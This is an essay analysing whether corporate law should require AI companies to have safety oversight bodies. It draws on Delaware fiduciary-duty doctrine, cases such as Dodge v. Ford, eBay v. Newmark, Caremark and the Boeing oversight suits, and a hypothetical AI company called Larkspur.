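# Should Corporate Law Require Safety Oversight Bodies at AI Companies?

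## What do a company's directors owe, and to whom?

Corporate law determines who runs a company, whose interests they must serve, and who can sue them when they fail. Most of it protects investors from the people who manage their money. Some legal scholars now want to use it for public safety as well. In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, Fan and Nguyen (2025) proposed amending corporate law to require AI startups to have a board-level AI Safety Committee. Their proposal is one version of a mandate, which is a legal requirement that certain AI companies have a safety oversight body. A safety oversight body is any standing body, inside or outside the board, with formal power to oversee the company's safety decisions. The most relevant companies are the frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

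The proposal to require safety oversight bodies exists because directors owe their legal duties to the corporation and its stockholders, while the worst accidents and abuses of AI would hurt people who own no stock. Examples in *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) include the misuse of drug-discovery systems to design biochemical weapons and the failure of AI that controls critical infrastructure. Stockholders normally risk only what they paid for their shares, because Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter I. Formation* shields them from the corporation's debts unless its charter provides otherwise. If a disaster cost more than the company and its insurers could pay, the victims would bear the rest.

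The law of the state where a corporation incorporates governs its dealings with its directors and stockholders, wherever it does business. That state is Delaware for 67.7% of Fortune 500 companies, according to the State of Delaware's *Facts and Myths*, so this section starts with Delaware law.

### Who runs the company

A corporation's founding document, its charter, sets its purpose, its classes of stock and any special limits on its managers. Stockholders supply capital and elect a board of directors, which chooses the chief executive and other officers, who do the daily work. Section 141(a) of Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers* puts the business and affairs of every corporation under the direction of its board, unless the statute or the charter provides otherwise.

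So although stockholders own shares, a Delaware board has no general obligation to follow their instructions. The practice note *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023) describes directors as "agents for the stockholders", which is misleading if taken literally, because an agent follows instructions. Stockholders can, however, replace the directors. A majority of the voting shares can ordinarily remove any of them, with or without cause.

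At startups these roles overlap. Fan and Nguyen explain that venture capital firms usually take preferred stock and board seats, which give them a say in hiring and firing managers. Formally, the chief executive is the weakest party in this arrangement. But in 2023, OpenAI's board had the authority to fire its chief executive, Sam Altman, and could not make the decision last. The board dismissed him on November 17. Three days later, nearly 670 of the company's 700 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. By November 22, Altman was back and most of the old board was gone.

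### Care, loyalty and good faith

Directors owe the corporation and its stockholders a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act carefully and loyally on their behalf. According to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*, the duty of care requires directors to inform themselves of the material facts before deciding and to read critically what management gives them, though they need not read everything. Courts step in only for gross negligence, a drastic departure from what a careful director would do. Voting on a model's release without opening the safety report, for example, would raise a duty of care issue.

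The duty of loyalty requires a director to advance the corporation's interests and keep his own out of the decision. A director who votes to release a model because he owns part of the data-center firm that will host it has a loyalty problem. Loyalty also includes good faith, which means an honest effort to serve the corporation by lawful means. A director fails to act in good faith if he knowingly has the company break the law, even if the company profits, or if he consciously ignores a known duty. This last failure is the basis for the duty of oversight, named after the 1996 Caremark case. Directors must try in good faith to set up a system that reports on central risks, and they must act on its warnings.

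Judges rarely reach the merits of a business decision because the business judgment rule presumes that directors decided in good faith, on adequate information and without a personal conflict, however badly the decision turned out. The presumption may not hold if most of the board had a conflicting interest, and the directors then generally have to show that the transaction was entirely fair to the corporation. The State of Delaware defends the light standard of care on the ground that rational stockholders would not want directors to fear hindsight whenever they take an honest risk. That is a reasonable account of what stockholders want, since they share in the gains, but it leaves out bystanders. The rule protects a board that delays a model over safety fears just as it protects one that releases the model despite them.

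Directors gained further protection after *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), in which the Delaware Supreme Court found that Trans Union's directors had sold the company without adequately informing themselves. The decision caused alarm, and the next year the legislature enacted section 102(b)(7), which lets a company's charter excuse directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care. Most public companies have such an exculpation clause, according to H2O's *DGCL § 102(b)(7) Exculpation* (2024), an online casebook page. The clause cannot cover disloyalty, bad faith, intentional misconduct, knowing violations of law or improper personal benefits.

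Officers have less protection than directors. Since August 2022, a charter can also excuse senior officers from damages for carelessness, but not in claims that stockholders bring on the corporation's behalf, and a court can still issue an injunction, according to National Law Review's *Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Section 102(b)(7)*. A chief executive who carelessly releases a dangerous product is therefore more exposed to liability, at least in theory, than the directors who allowed it.

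### One complaint, from filing to trial

Stockholders enforce these duties in court. When the harm is to the corporation itself, they use a derivative suit, which a stockholder brings on the corporation's behalf, usually against its directors. Any damages go to the corporation. H2O's *Shareholder Litigation* calls fiduciary duties "toothless" without stockholder litigation.

A hypothetical Delaware company, Larkspur AI, has listed shares, eight directors and an exculpation clause. It releases a model despite a written warning from its safety staff. Criminals use the model to shut down hospitals, and Larkspur pays $2 billion to settle the hospitals' claims. A pension fund that holds Larkspur stock wants the directors to repay the company. Patients harmed by the shutdown might sue Larkspur for their injuries, but they cannot bring the fund's case because the directors owed them no fiduciary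 duty.

The fund must have owned its stock when the board approved the release. H2O's *Stockholder Litigation* finds this condition in both the statute and the rules of the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court. The fund also needs to learn what the directors knew, but it cannot use the ordinary process for forcing the other side to hand over evidence until the judge has ruled on the directors' motion to dismiss. In a Boeing case of June 2025, the judge refused the plaintiffs documents that Boeing had already produced in a parallel federal suit. Stanisci's *Delaware Court of Chancery Reaffirms Bar Against Discovery to Plead Demand Futility* observes that this leaves a formal request to inspect the company's books and records as the main source of facts. If the safety staff's warning is not in the papers that Larkspur has to show, the fund may never see it.

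Many of these suits have ended at the next step. The claim belongs to Larkspur, so Larkspur's board decides whether to sue. To bypass the board, the fund must plead specific facts showing that a demand to sue would have been futile because at least half the directors, here four of the eight, could not judge the matter impartially. Morris James (2025), a Delaware law firm, sets out the test in its note on a dismissed case about the software company Palantir. A director counts towards the half if he took a material personal benefit from the misconduct, faces a substantial likelihood of liability, or lacks independence from someone who meets either of those conditions.

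Suppose the fund can count the chief executive, and a co-founder who draws a salary from him, as directors who can't impartially decide whether the company should sue. It still needs two more. It argues that the other directors face liability for approving the release, but the exculpation clause protects them from damages for carelessness, so the fund must plead facts that suggest bad faith. The minutes show that the directors read the warning, questioned the staff for an hour and accepted the chief executive's assurances. They were wrong, perhaps foolishly so, but those facts don't suggest bad faith, and the suit fails.

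Arguing that the founder held sway over his colleagues would probably not have saved the suit. In November 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of a suit over The Trade Desk, an advertising technology company, because the plaintiffs had no specific facts to show that directors could not exercise independent judgment, according to Akin Gump's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Chancery Court’s Dismissal in Trade Desk Derivative Suit* (2025). A recent amendment to the statute also strengthens the presumption that certain directors are independent. Suits can still proceed under the amendment. A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Applies Section 144 Heightened Independence Presumption* (2026) describes a suit over directors' pay in which the judge applied the new presumption but let part of the case continue. Unsuccessful suits can also take years. In the Delaware Court of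 Chancery's *Ritchie v. Baker* (2025), a derivative suit with a 2022 case number, the judge granted the motion to dismiss in July 2025.

If the fund had found an email in which directors agreed to ignore the warning, the suit might have survived. Larkspur's board could then have appointed a special litigation committee of disinterested directors to investigate and, if it saw fit, recommend dismissal. Document production and depositions come next, and they cost both sides enough to make settlement attractive. Settlements usually bring changes in procedure. Cornerstone Research's *Parallel Derivative Action Settlement Outcomes 2026 Midyear Review and Analysis* (2026) covers 164 settled derivative suits that ran alongside securities class actions (investors' suits over misleading statements) between 2019 and mid-2026. Of these settlements, 93% included governance reforms, but only 24% included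 money beyond the plaintiffs' lawyers' fees. The sample leaves out suits that ended without a settlement, so it overstates how well plaintiffs do overall.

Trials are even rarer. Meta's stockholders sued its directors over the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal, seeking at least $7 billion. In July 2025 the case became the first with Caremark-type claims to reach trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026). It settled after one day of testimony. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026) reports that the settlement was for $190 million, less than 3% of the sum first sought, and that insurers are paying it. The money goes to Meta. Meta also agreed to stronger privacy monitoring and protection for employee complaints, according to Insurance Journal (2025), and any benefit to the Facebook users whose data was at issue comes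 from those changes.

The best count of how often directors pay out of their own pockets covers 1980 to 2005. For *Outside Director Liability*, Black, Cheffins and Klausner (2006) searched court records and interviewed lawyers, insurers and brokers. They found five derivative suits in which outside directors, those with no management job, went to trial for damages. Plaintiffs won two, and no outside director paid anything. Across all the stockholder suits and regulatory actions they studied, which excluded insider trading, they found thirteen cases in which outside directors had paid damages or legal costs themselves. One was *Van Gorkom*, and even there the buyer of the company covered most of a $23.5 million settlement and asked each director to give $135,000 to charity. The chief executive made the gift for several who would have struggled to afford it. Black and colleagues acknowledge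 that they may have missed some early settlements, and their figures don't cover the last twenty years, though the Meta settlement fits the pattern. They concluded that directors who perform badly have more to fear from lost time, aggravation and damage to their reputations than from having to pay.

### Whom the corporation is for

In 1931 Adolf Berle, a law professor at Columbia, argued in the *Harvard Law Review* that managers hold all their powers in trust for the stockholders, a position now called stockholder primacy. E. Merrick Dodd of Harvard replied in the same journal in 1932 that a business corporation has a social service to perform as well as profits to make, so its managers may also weigh the interests of employees, customers and the public. Stakeholder governance grew out of this view. Later that year Berle raised a practical objection, that freeing managers from their duty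 to stockholders would leave them answerable to nobody until somebody offered a clear and enforceable scheme of responsibilities to these other people. Delaware's statute does not settle the dispute, since a charter may give the corporation's purpose as any lawful act or activity. The state's own account of its law is closer to Berle's position. In that account, directors have wide discretion over how to seek profit, but are expected to consider which legal and ethical course will produce the best outcome for stockholders. The public benefit corporation, a newer form whose directors must balance returns against other interests, is somewhat closer to Dodd's position.

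### Bodies that can and cannot say no

A safety oversight body is one attempt at the enforceable scheme that Berle asked for. Its effectiveness depends largely on where its power comes from, and companies use similar names for bodies with very different powers.

A board safety committee consists of directors. An outside scientist can advise it but cannot join without becoming a director and taking on a director's duties. Section 141(c) of the Delaware Code allows the board to give the committee nearly all of its authority, except over bylaw changes and most matters that need a stockholder vote. The board could therefore pass a resolution giving the committee the power to block a release, though it can ordinarily take that power back.

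An advisory ethics board may include anyone. Schuett and colleagues define an ethics board as a collective body meant to promote an organization's ethical behavior, and note that it usually cannot force the directors to do anything. Google closed its external AI council one week after announcing it, following protests over some of its members. At Axon, which makes Tasers, nine of the eleven ethics board members resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. Meta's Oversight Board is an exception because its decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram bind the company. A board that can only advise does not count as a safety oversight body because it has no formal power.

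Internal auditors are employees who check whether the company's controls work as management claims. Most directors work part-time and depend on management for their information, so Schuett and colleagues think internal auditors could be an independent ally of the board. The auditors investigate and report, but someone else decides whether to stop a release. Section 141(e) protects directors who rely on the auditors' reports in good faith.

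An outside trust can influence a company by electing directors. Under section 141(d), a charter may give the holders of one class of stock the right to elect one or more directors, and a trust can hold that class. Under section 141(k), only that class can remove those directors without cause, so ordinary investors cannot vote them out at will. The trust does not decide on releases itself, and the directors it elects owe the same fiduciary duties as every other director. A charter can go further, because section 141(a) allows it to give some of the board's powers to people outside the board, who then take on the duties attached to those powers.

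### May, must and should

Three questions about such bodies are often confused. The first is whether directors may put safety first when it costs the company money. That depends on how broadly the business judgment rule applies and whether a board has to connect its caution to the stockholders' interests at all. The second is whether directors must attend to safety. That depends mainly on the duty of oversight, and in practice on whether a stockholder complaint like the one against Larkspur can survive a motion to dismiss.

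Whether a statute should require directors to set up a safety oversight body is a policy question that their existing duties and discretion do not settle. Someone who thinks directors already have a duty to oversee safety might call a mandate redundant, or might want one because stockholders so seldom manage to enforce that duty. Someone who thinks directors are free to choose caution can still doubt that they will when competitors are close behind. Delaware's general corporation statute currently leaves the choice to directors. Under section 141(c), a board "may designate" committees, and nothing there requires it to have one for safety.

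## May directors give up profit for public safety?

Fiduciary duty generally doesn't force directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation to put profit before safety, although people often claim that it does at AI companies. Directors may delay a model, cancel it or spend heavily on testing, and a court will almost always leave the decision alone if they can honestly connect it to the company's long-run value. They get into trouble when they admit that stockholders will never benefit, or when they sell the company for less than they could get. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, according to an Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News (2026). Their directors must therefore also weigh the public's interests, which makes giving up profit for safety easier to justify than at an ordinary corporation.

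### Ford's dividends and Wrigley's lights

The usual authority for the claim is the Michigan Supreme Court's *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (1919). In the year to July 1916, the Ford Motor Company made almost $60 million. Henry Ford, who owned 58% of the stock, decided that stockholders would receive only their regular dividends of $1.2 million a year. He planned to put the rest into the business, including a new smelter, and to cut the price of a car from $440 to $360. The company could already sell more cars than it could make, so the judges estimated the price cut would cost it at least $48 million. John and Horace Dodge, who owned a tenth of the company, sued for a larger dividend and an end to the expansion.

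Ford said he wanted to employ more men and help them build up their lives and homes. The judges inferred from his testimony that he thought the company had made too much money and ought to share it with the public. They replied that a business corporation exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders", and that directors may choose how to pursue that purpose but may not replace it with another. The company could have built a hospital for its employees as an incidental expense, but the directors could not adopt a general plan to benefit mankind at the other stockholders' expense.

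The result was milder than that language suggests. The Dodges got their dividend, but the judges let the expansion go ahead because companies often have to plan for a distant future and "judges are not business experts". They also listed wages and prices among the matters for directors to decide. Rhee (2023) calls the famous sentence about stockholders' profit a gratuitous remark. That seems half right, because the judges needed some account of what directors are for to award the dividend, but could have used a narrower one.

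Ford may also have had commercial motives that he preferred to keep quiet. Roe's *Dodge v. Ford* (2021) argues that he needed cash for the huge River Rouge factory and had raised wages to keep out union organizers and motivate his workers. The company had a very profitable monopoly, and telling a court that he was protecting it would have hurt the brand with workers and car buyers. If Roe is right, Ford lost partly because he gave the court only his public-spirited reasons. A lawyer advising an AI company's board would tell it to put its business reasons on the record.

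In *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968), by contrast, the court sided with a board that had given up revenue. According to Illinois Courts, William Shlensky, who owned two shares in the Chicago Cubs, sued in 1966 to make the team install lights at Wrigley Field. He argued that the team was losing money by refusing to play at night. The owner, Philip Wrigley, believed that baseball was a daytime sport, and the ballpark's neighbors feared noise, drunkenness and vandalism after dark. An Illinois court heard the case, but the Cubs were a Delaware corporation, according to H2O's *Shlensky v. Wrigley*.

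According to H2O's summary, the court refused to second-guess the board without fraud, illegality or a conflict of interest. The judges also offered their own business reason for daytime baseball, that a decline in the neighborhood might keep fans away and lower the ballpark's value. Wrigley did not have to prove that this would happen, or even that it was his main reason. Most safety decisions at an AI company have a stronger business case than daytime baseball did.

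### The craigslist case

The Delaware decision that should worry a public-spirited board most is *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), and the full opinion is on the website of the Delaware Courts. Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster controlled craigslist, which gave away most of its classified advertising. eBay owned 28.4% of the company and had started a competing site. In January 2008 the two men, acting as directors, adopted three measures against it:

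- They staggered the election of directors, so that eBay could no longer put someone on the board by itself.
- They adopted a "poison pill", under which a flood of nearly free shares would dilute any outsider who acquired 15% of the company.
- They offered new shares to any stockholder who gave craigslist the first chance to buy his stock. They accepted the offer themselves and eBay did not, which cut eBay's stake to 24.9%.

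Newmark and Buckmaster defended the poison pill as a way to protect craigslist's public-service culture after their deaths, when their heirs might sell to eBay. The judge said he admired their wish to serve communities, but he rescinded the pill. The two men had accepted millions of dollars from eBay and chosen a for-profit corporation. In his view, the "Inc." in the company's name had to mean at least that directors would promote its value for the benefit of its stockholders.

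Under the same opinion, directors have wide discretion to give to charity, pay employees more or promote a particular culture. The court will not question a rational judgment that these things ultimately help stockholders. Newmark and Buckmaster lost because they made no serious attempt to show that refusing to make more money would ever help stockholders. The judge also found that they used culture as a pretext for punishing eBay. An AI company that sells to hospitals and banks should find it easier to show that a reputation for caution brings in business.

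The level of scrutiny mattered too. Because directors might use a poison pill to protect their own positions, Newmark and Buckmaster had to show that they had reasonably identified a threat to the company and responded in proportion. The judge rescinded the pill and the share offer, according to Richards, Layton & Finger's *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark* (2010). He upheld the staggered elections, which the two men had adopted on the same day as the pill, because he reviewed them under the more lenient business judgment rule. A decision to postpone a model is an ordinary business decision, so courts would normally review it under that rule too.

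The judge added that if the two men had been the only stockholders affected, there would have been no one to object. A founder can run an ordinary corporation at a loss for the public good if every stockholder agrees, but he gives up much of that freedom when he takes money from investors who expect a return.

In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, Laster (2024) distinguishes the standard of conduct from the standard of review, which makes *Dodge* and *Shlensky* easier to reconcile. The standard of conduct is what the law expects of directors, which in Delaware is to promote the corporation's value for its stockholders. The standard of review is the test a judge uses to decide whether they have done so, and for most business decisions it requires only a rational business purpose. A conscientious director might therefore feel bound to release a profitable model that no court would make him release.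 The common claim has some truth as a description of what directors are supposed to aim at, but it is a poor prediction of what will happen to them in court.

### A three-month delay in court

Suppose the safety staff at the hypothetical Larkspur AI find that a new model gives usable instructions for attacking power grids. Fixing the model will take three months, and the finance chief estimates that waiting will cost $600 million in profit. The directors read both reports, question the staff and vote to wait. They record in the minutes that they did so because a disaster would bring lawsuits and drive away customers. A pension fund that owns Larkspur stock sues to make the directors repay the $600 million to the company.

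The fund would first have to show why the board should not control the lawsuit. If it managed that, the judge would choose a standard of review. The business judgment rule would apply because nobody is trying to take over Larkspur and no director gains from the delay. The fund would have little to rebut it with, because the directors own Larkspur stock and lose money along with the other shareholders. They also read the reports before voting and gave a business reason they believed. The judge would then ask only whether the delay had any rational business purpose. The fund would lose, because avoiding lawsuits and keeping customers is plainly such a purpose.

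The judge would not ask whether the delay was worth $600 million. Suppose the staff had estimated that an immediate release carried a 1% chance of a disaster causing $500 billion in damage, and suppose the repair would remove that risk. The expected harm from an immediate release would be $5 billion. But if Larkspur is worth $30 billion, its stockholders cannot lose more than that, so their expected loss is only $300 million, half the cost of waiting. On those figures, the delay would prevent far more expected harm than it cost, but it would leave the stockholders $300 million worse off in expectation.

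The directors would probably still win, because such estimates are rough and the sum leaves out benefits that a reasonable director might expect, such as an easier time with regulators or in hiring engineers. But a board that cared only about stockholders and trusted the estimates would release the model. The business case for safety weakens as the possible disaster grows relative to the company, because stockholders bear a smaller share of the harm.

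The directors would probably lose if the other facts were the same but they had recorded in the minutes that they accepted the staff's figures, expected no benefit to Larkspur now or later, and were waiting solely because the public's safety mattered more to them than the stockholders' returns. The fund could then argue that they knowingly pursued something other than the company's value, which is a breach of good faith that Larkspur's exculpation clause does not cover. *Dodge* concerned a dividend and the craigslist ruling concerned a takeover defense, so neither case settles what a Delaware judge would do about a delayed product. If a statute had forbidden the release, the directors would not have needed a business reason to delay it.

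It is uncomfortable that so much depends on a paragraph that any competent lawyer would have rewritten. Ford and the craigslist directors had both openly admitted that maximizing stockholders' wealth was not their aim, according to an article in *AUBLR Volume 2 Issue 1*, a law review. Directors who act the same way without admitting it are much safer. But reciting a business justification that nobody believes is also risky. The craigslist judge heard the witnesses and decided that the company's distinctive culture was a fiction invoked for the trial, and emails among Larkspur's directors might likewise contradict their minutes. Most directors will not need to pretend, because someone who fears an attack on the power grid for the public's sake can also sincerely believe that it would be terrible for business.

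### When the company is for sale

Directors can't justify a sacrifice of profit by its long-run benefit to stockholders if a cash sale of the company will end those stockholders' ownership first. In *Revlon v. MacAndrews & Forbes* (1986), the Delaware Supreme Court held that once a board has decided on such a sale, it must seek the best price reasonably available. The Delaware Courts opinion on craigslist quotes a passage from *Revlon* that allows directors to consider other groups only if stockholders receive some rationally related benefit, and in a cash sale the only benefit left for stockholders is the price.

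Suppose Larkspur's board decides to sell the company and receives two cash offers, equally certain to go through. One buyer offers $30 billion and promises to keep the safety staff. The other offers $36 billion and plans to dismiss them and release the model at once. If Larkspur is an ordinary corporation, its directors cannot take the lower offer to protect the public. A year earlier, they might have spent much of that $6 billion difference on safety research with little legal risk.

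Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to make a similar point in the story carried by Boston 25 News. In his view, even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to police the public square, they would have breached their duties by refusing his offer, because it was far more than their advisers said the company was worth. He says a public benefit corporation is meant to avoid that situation.

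This goes somewhat further than *Revlon*, which applies once a board has decided to sell. A board that wants its company to stay independent has more freedom to resist a bid, and the judge in the craigslist case listed an underpriced bid as a legitimate reason for using a poison pill. But Twitter's directors could hardly have called the bid underpriced if their own advisers thought it generous. They would have had to rely mainly on their distrust of the buyer, and the craigslist directors had little success with a similar argument. An AI company's board could therefore maintain a cautious policy for years, at real cost, and then have to sell the company to the bidder most likely to abandon that policy.

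### Harm to the rest of the economy

James McRitchie, a Meta stockholder, argued that directors' duty to stockholders requires them to protect everyone else too. Prudent investors diversify, he reasoned, so their returns depend mostly on the whole market, which follows the economy over time. A company that raises its own profits by damaging the economy therefore hurts most of its own stockholders through the other shares they hold. McRitchie concluded that directors must manage the company in the way that is best for the economy.

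For example, an index fund might own 5% of every listed company. If one company makes an extra $1 billion from a release that costs the others $10 billion, the fund gains $50 million and loses $500 million, so its investors would be better off without the release.

Meta suited the argument because institutional investors held 75% of its publicly traded shares, and many of them were legally required to diversify. Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, held about $67.6 billion of Meta stock, and the company required even its outside directors to own at least $750,000 worth. McRitchie argued that these holdings gave the directors a conflict of interest, and that they should therefore have to prove their decisions were entirely fair. He relied on news reports that Meta had put user engagement ahead of safety, including the mental health of teenage girls. As a fallback, he proposed applying the new duty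 first to companies with an outsized effect on the economy, which would probably include the frontier developers.

Laster dismissed the case in April 2024. He accepted McRitchie's factual allegations for the purposes of the motion and agreed that they would support a claim if McRitchie was right about the law. But directors owe their duties to the corporation and to its stockholders only as owners of that company. American courts have taken this view since the first half of the nineteenth century, and many Delaware Supreme Court decisions assume it, so a trial judge was not free to adopt another. One of the cases McRitchie cited went against him, because the court there had approved a charitable gift on the basis that the directors rationally believed it would help the company.

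Laster also doubted that the change would be wise. Judges would have to decide whether a company's choices had harmed the economy as a whole, which is much harder than deciding whether a director took a bribe. He observed that the law can address harm to third parties in other ways, such as by banning or taxing the activity, and that a company persuaded by McRitchie could write a duty to diversified investors into its charter. At Meta, that would need the support of Zuckerberg, who owned 13.6% of the equity but held a majority of the votes.

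The ruling limits what stockholders can demand, but directors can still act to prevent public harm when they can connect doing so to Meta's own value. Even a victory for McRitchie would have protected the public only indirectly, because harm to people lowers the value of an investment portfolio only if it reduces the profits of companies in the portfolio. A disaster that killed many thousands of people in a country with few listed companies might barely affect it.

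### Pressure outside the courtroom

Directors can lose their seats even if they have nothing to fear from a lawsuit. At Meta, Zuckerberg has enough votes to choose the board, so his willingness to accept a costly delay matters more than *Dodge*. Where no shareholder has control, disappointed investors can elect other directors or sell their shares to a bidder who promises to replace the board.

Pay also encourages executives to put profit ahead of safety. McRitchie's complaint alleged that Meta tied its compensation programs solely to the company's financial performance and gave executives large grants of stock. If Larkspur's $600 million delay lowers the company's value by 2%, an executive with $50 million of its stock loses $1 million. No court would treat that as a conflict of interest, since every other stockholder loses in proportion, but it gives him a financial reason to doubt the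 safety staff's report.

Companies that need to raise money must also satisfy prospective investors. Directors owe these investors no fiduciary duty, but the investors can still put pressure on them by declining to invest. Anthropic was preparing in 2026 to sell shares to the public, and the story carried by Boston 25 News describes new pressure on it to deliver profits. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly. Gadinis sees an advantage in going public, because more people will ask the company questions and it will want to answer them to win investors' trust. That may help, though investors will probably ask more about revenue than about public safety.

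Competition may be the hardest pressure for directors to resist. Kreps wonders whether American companies will rethink their guardrails as competition grows, including from Chinese open-source models that are likely to answer whatever a user asks. Henry Ford could afford to cut his prices because he sold every car he could make, but Larkspur's customers might sign with a competitor during the three-month delay and never come back. If that competitor releases a model with the same flaw, the delay does little for the public, and Larkspur's directors will find it harder to justify the $600 million to their stockholders.

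## Must directors already oversee safety?

The duty of oversight very likely requires a frontier developer's directors to watch for dangerous behavior by its models, although no court appears to have ruled on the point. But the duty is easy to satisfy. Directors who put safety on the agenda, read regular reports and respond to them in good faith will almost never have to pay damages, even if their response fails and people die.

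### Two ways to breach the duty

Caremark, a health-care company, paid about $250 million after prosecutors accused it of rewarding doctors for referring patients. Its stockholders sued the directors for failing to notice. In 1996 a Delaware judge approved a settlement and wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure information about such conduct reaches them. Only "a sustained or systematic failure" to exercise oversight would show that they had not tried in good faith.

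The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this standard in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) and described two ways to breach it. Directors can fail to set up any system of reporting and control, or they can set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it, for instance by ignoring a clear warning, or "red flag."

*Stone* also placed the duty under loyalty rather than care. Patrick Meson, a corporate lawyer, explains that an exculpation clause therefore does not protect a director who consciously disregards the need for an oversight system. But plaintiffs must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job. As the Delaware judge Morgan Zurn explained in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (2026), even gross negligence is not enough, and in Delaware corporate law that means something close to recklessness. A director probably breaches the duty if he never asks for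 a safety report because he would rather not know, but probably not if he skims a report, misunderstands it and does nothing.

### Ice cream and airplanes

Judges often call an oversight claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporate law" for a plaintiff, a phrase Mondaq (2021) quotes from the first Boeing decision. The claim became somewhat easier to bring after the Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). The case arose from a listeria outbreak in early 2015 that killed three people and was linked to Blue Bell Creameries, one of the country's largest ice cream makers. The company recalled all its products, closed all its plants and laid off more than a third of its workers, and a stockholder sued the directors.

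The trial judge dismissed the suit because he thought the complaint challenged how well Blue Bell had monitored food safety, not whether it did. The Supreme Court reversed because the complaint gave good reason to think that the board had not monitored food safety, even if managers had. According to Troutman, a law firm, the complaint alleged that no board committee was responsible for food safety and that no process required management to keep the board informed about it. The board had no schedule for considering the subject, and its minutes recorded no regular discussion of it. Blue Bell's tests had repeatedly found listeria, but the minutes did not mention the results, according to Midpage's *Marchand II v. Barnhill*.

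Blue Bell's directors could point to the company's compliance with federal food rules, but this did not help them much, because a company can follow many of the rules while its board hears nothing about safety. Under JD Supra's interpretation of the opinion, a court may infer a breach if the board's regular reports omit an "intrinsically critical" compliance issue. Food safety was critical to Blue Bell because the company sold only ice cream. Blue Bell was also privately held, as Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors* notes, so staying private does not exempt a frontier developer from the duty.

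A few months later, in *Clovis*, a Delaware judge let a similar claim proceed against the directors of Clovis Oncology, a company that had staked its future on one cancer drug. The board did receive reports, but the plaintiffs alleged that it ignored signs that managers were breaking the rules of the drug's clinical trial. The judge wrote that a board must exercise its oversight "more rigorously" when a risk is mission-critical, meaning so central to the business that courts expect the board itself to monitor it.

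Boeing's board faced both kinds of claim. Two of the company's 737 MAX airplanes crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software that depended on a single faulty sensor pushed the plane's nose down. When Zurn decided *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), she relied heavily on what the board's papers left out:

- From 2011 until August 2019 the board had five standing committees, and none of their charters mentioned airplane safety.
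- The Audit Committee was responsible for risk in general, but its yearly reviews of compliance risk did not cover airplane safety. It never discussed the safety of the 737 MAX between the plane's development and its grounding.
- Safety was not a regular item on the board's agenda, according to Study Buddy Pro's *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, a case summary.
- Directors relied on whatever managers chose to tell them, and employees' complaints about production pressure never reached them, according to another summary, LexPlug's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*.

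Those facts supported the claim that Boeing's board had no system for overseeing safety. The first crash supported the other claim, that directors ignored red flags. The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021) explains that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged this about the period between the two crashes.

At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' specific allegations are true, and these never went to trial. Boeing's board had set up an Aerospace Safety Committee in August 2019, five months after the second crash. In November 2021 the company settled the suit for $237.5 million. It also agreed to new reporting requirements for the committee and the full board, and to have at least three directors with relevant expertise. The lawsuit therefore strengthened an existing board safety committee.

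Under *Marchand*, directors have wide discretion to design an oversight system that suits their business. The court did not hold in either *Marchand* or *Boeing* that they must have a safety committee. It treated the lack of one as evidence that the board had not tried to oversee safety, and another board might show that it had tried by having all its members discuss safety every month.

A committee that exists mostly on paper won't protect directors either. The audit committee of Kandi Technologies, an electric-vehicle parts maker, failed to act on years of warnings from auditors. In *Hughes v. Hu* (2020), the judge refused to accept these "trappings of oversight" as a defense, according to *The Ungovernable Machine*, a Stanford Law School post about boards and self-improving AI.

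Executives also owe this duty. In a 2023 case about sexual misconduct at McDonald's, a Delaware judge held that the former head of human resources had a duty of oversight within his own department. Officers must set up ways to collect information in their areas and report red flags to the board. At an AI company, this would apply to whoever runs safety testing. Matera observes in *Algorithmic Oversight* that such officers often work closer to the company's AI systems than the board does. Stockholders may still struggle to sue officers. In the first Boeing case, Zurn dismissed the claims against officers because the plaintiffs had not shown that the board could not pursue those claims itself.

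### The board that was paying attention

In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew off a Boeing 737 at 15,000 feet, and eight people suffered minor injuries. Workers had removed four bolts during a repair and never put them back. Stockholders sued again, and Zurn dismissed the case in August 2026. Her reasons are the best recent guide to what the duty doesn't require.

Boeing's directors now discussed safety at every board meeting. The safety committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years. The committee and the rest of the board had received reports about inexperienced workers, defective parts from a supplier, debris left inside aircraft, and employees who wrongly stamped work as complete. The plaintiffs filled 95 pages with these reports and called nearly all of them red flags. Zurn replied that treating the reports this way risked turning thorough reporting from "a best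 practice into evidence of disloyalty."

Under her ruling, a red flag must reach the directors. It must be such a clear sign that the company is breaking the law or heading for a disaster that ignoring it implies the directors consciously disregarded their duty. It must also concern misconduct similar to what later caused the harm. Reports about debris did not count, because debris had nothing to do with the missing bolts.

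The false stamps were a harder case. Management told the board in 2023 that the problem had held steady since 2021 and that efforts to fix it had not yet helped meaningfully. Zurn still found no bad faith, because managers had looked for the causes, trained employees and reported on their progress. A board can apparently know about a compliance problem for three years without acting in bad faith, if management keeps working on it. This is generous to directors, but a stricter rule would give them a reason to ask for fewer reports.

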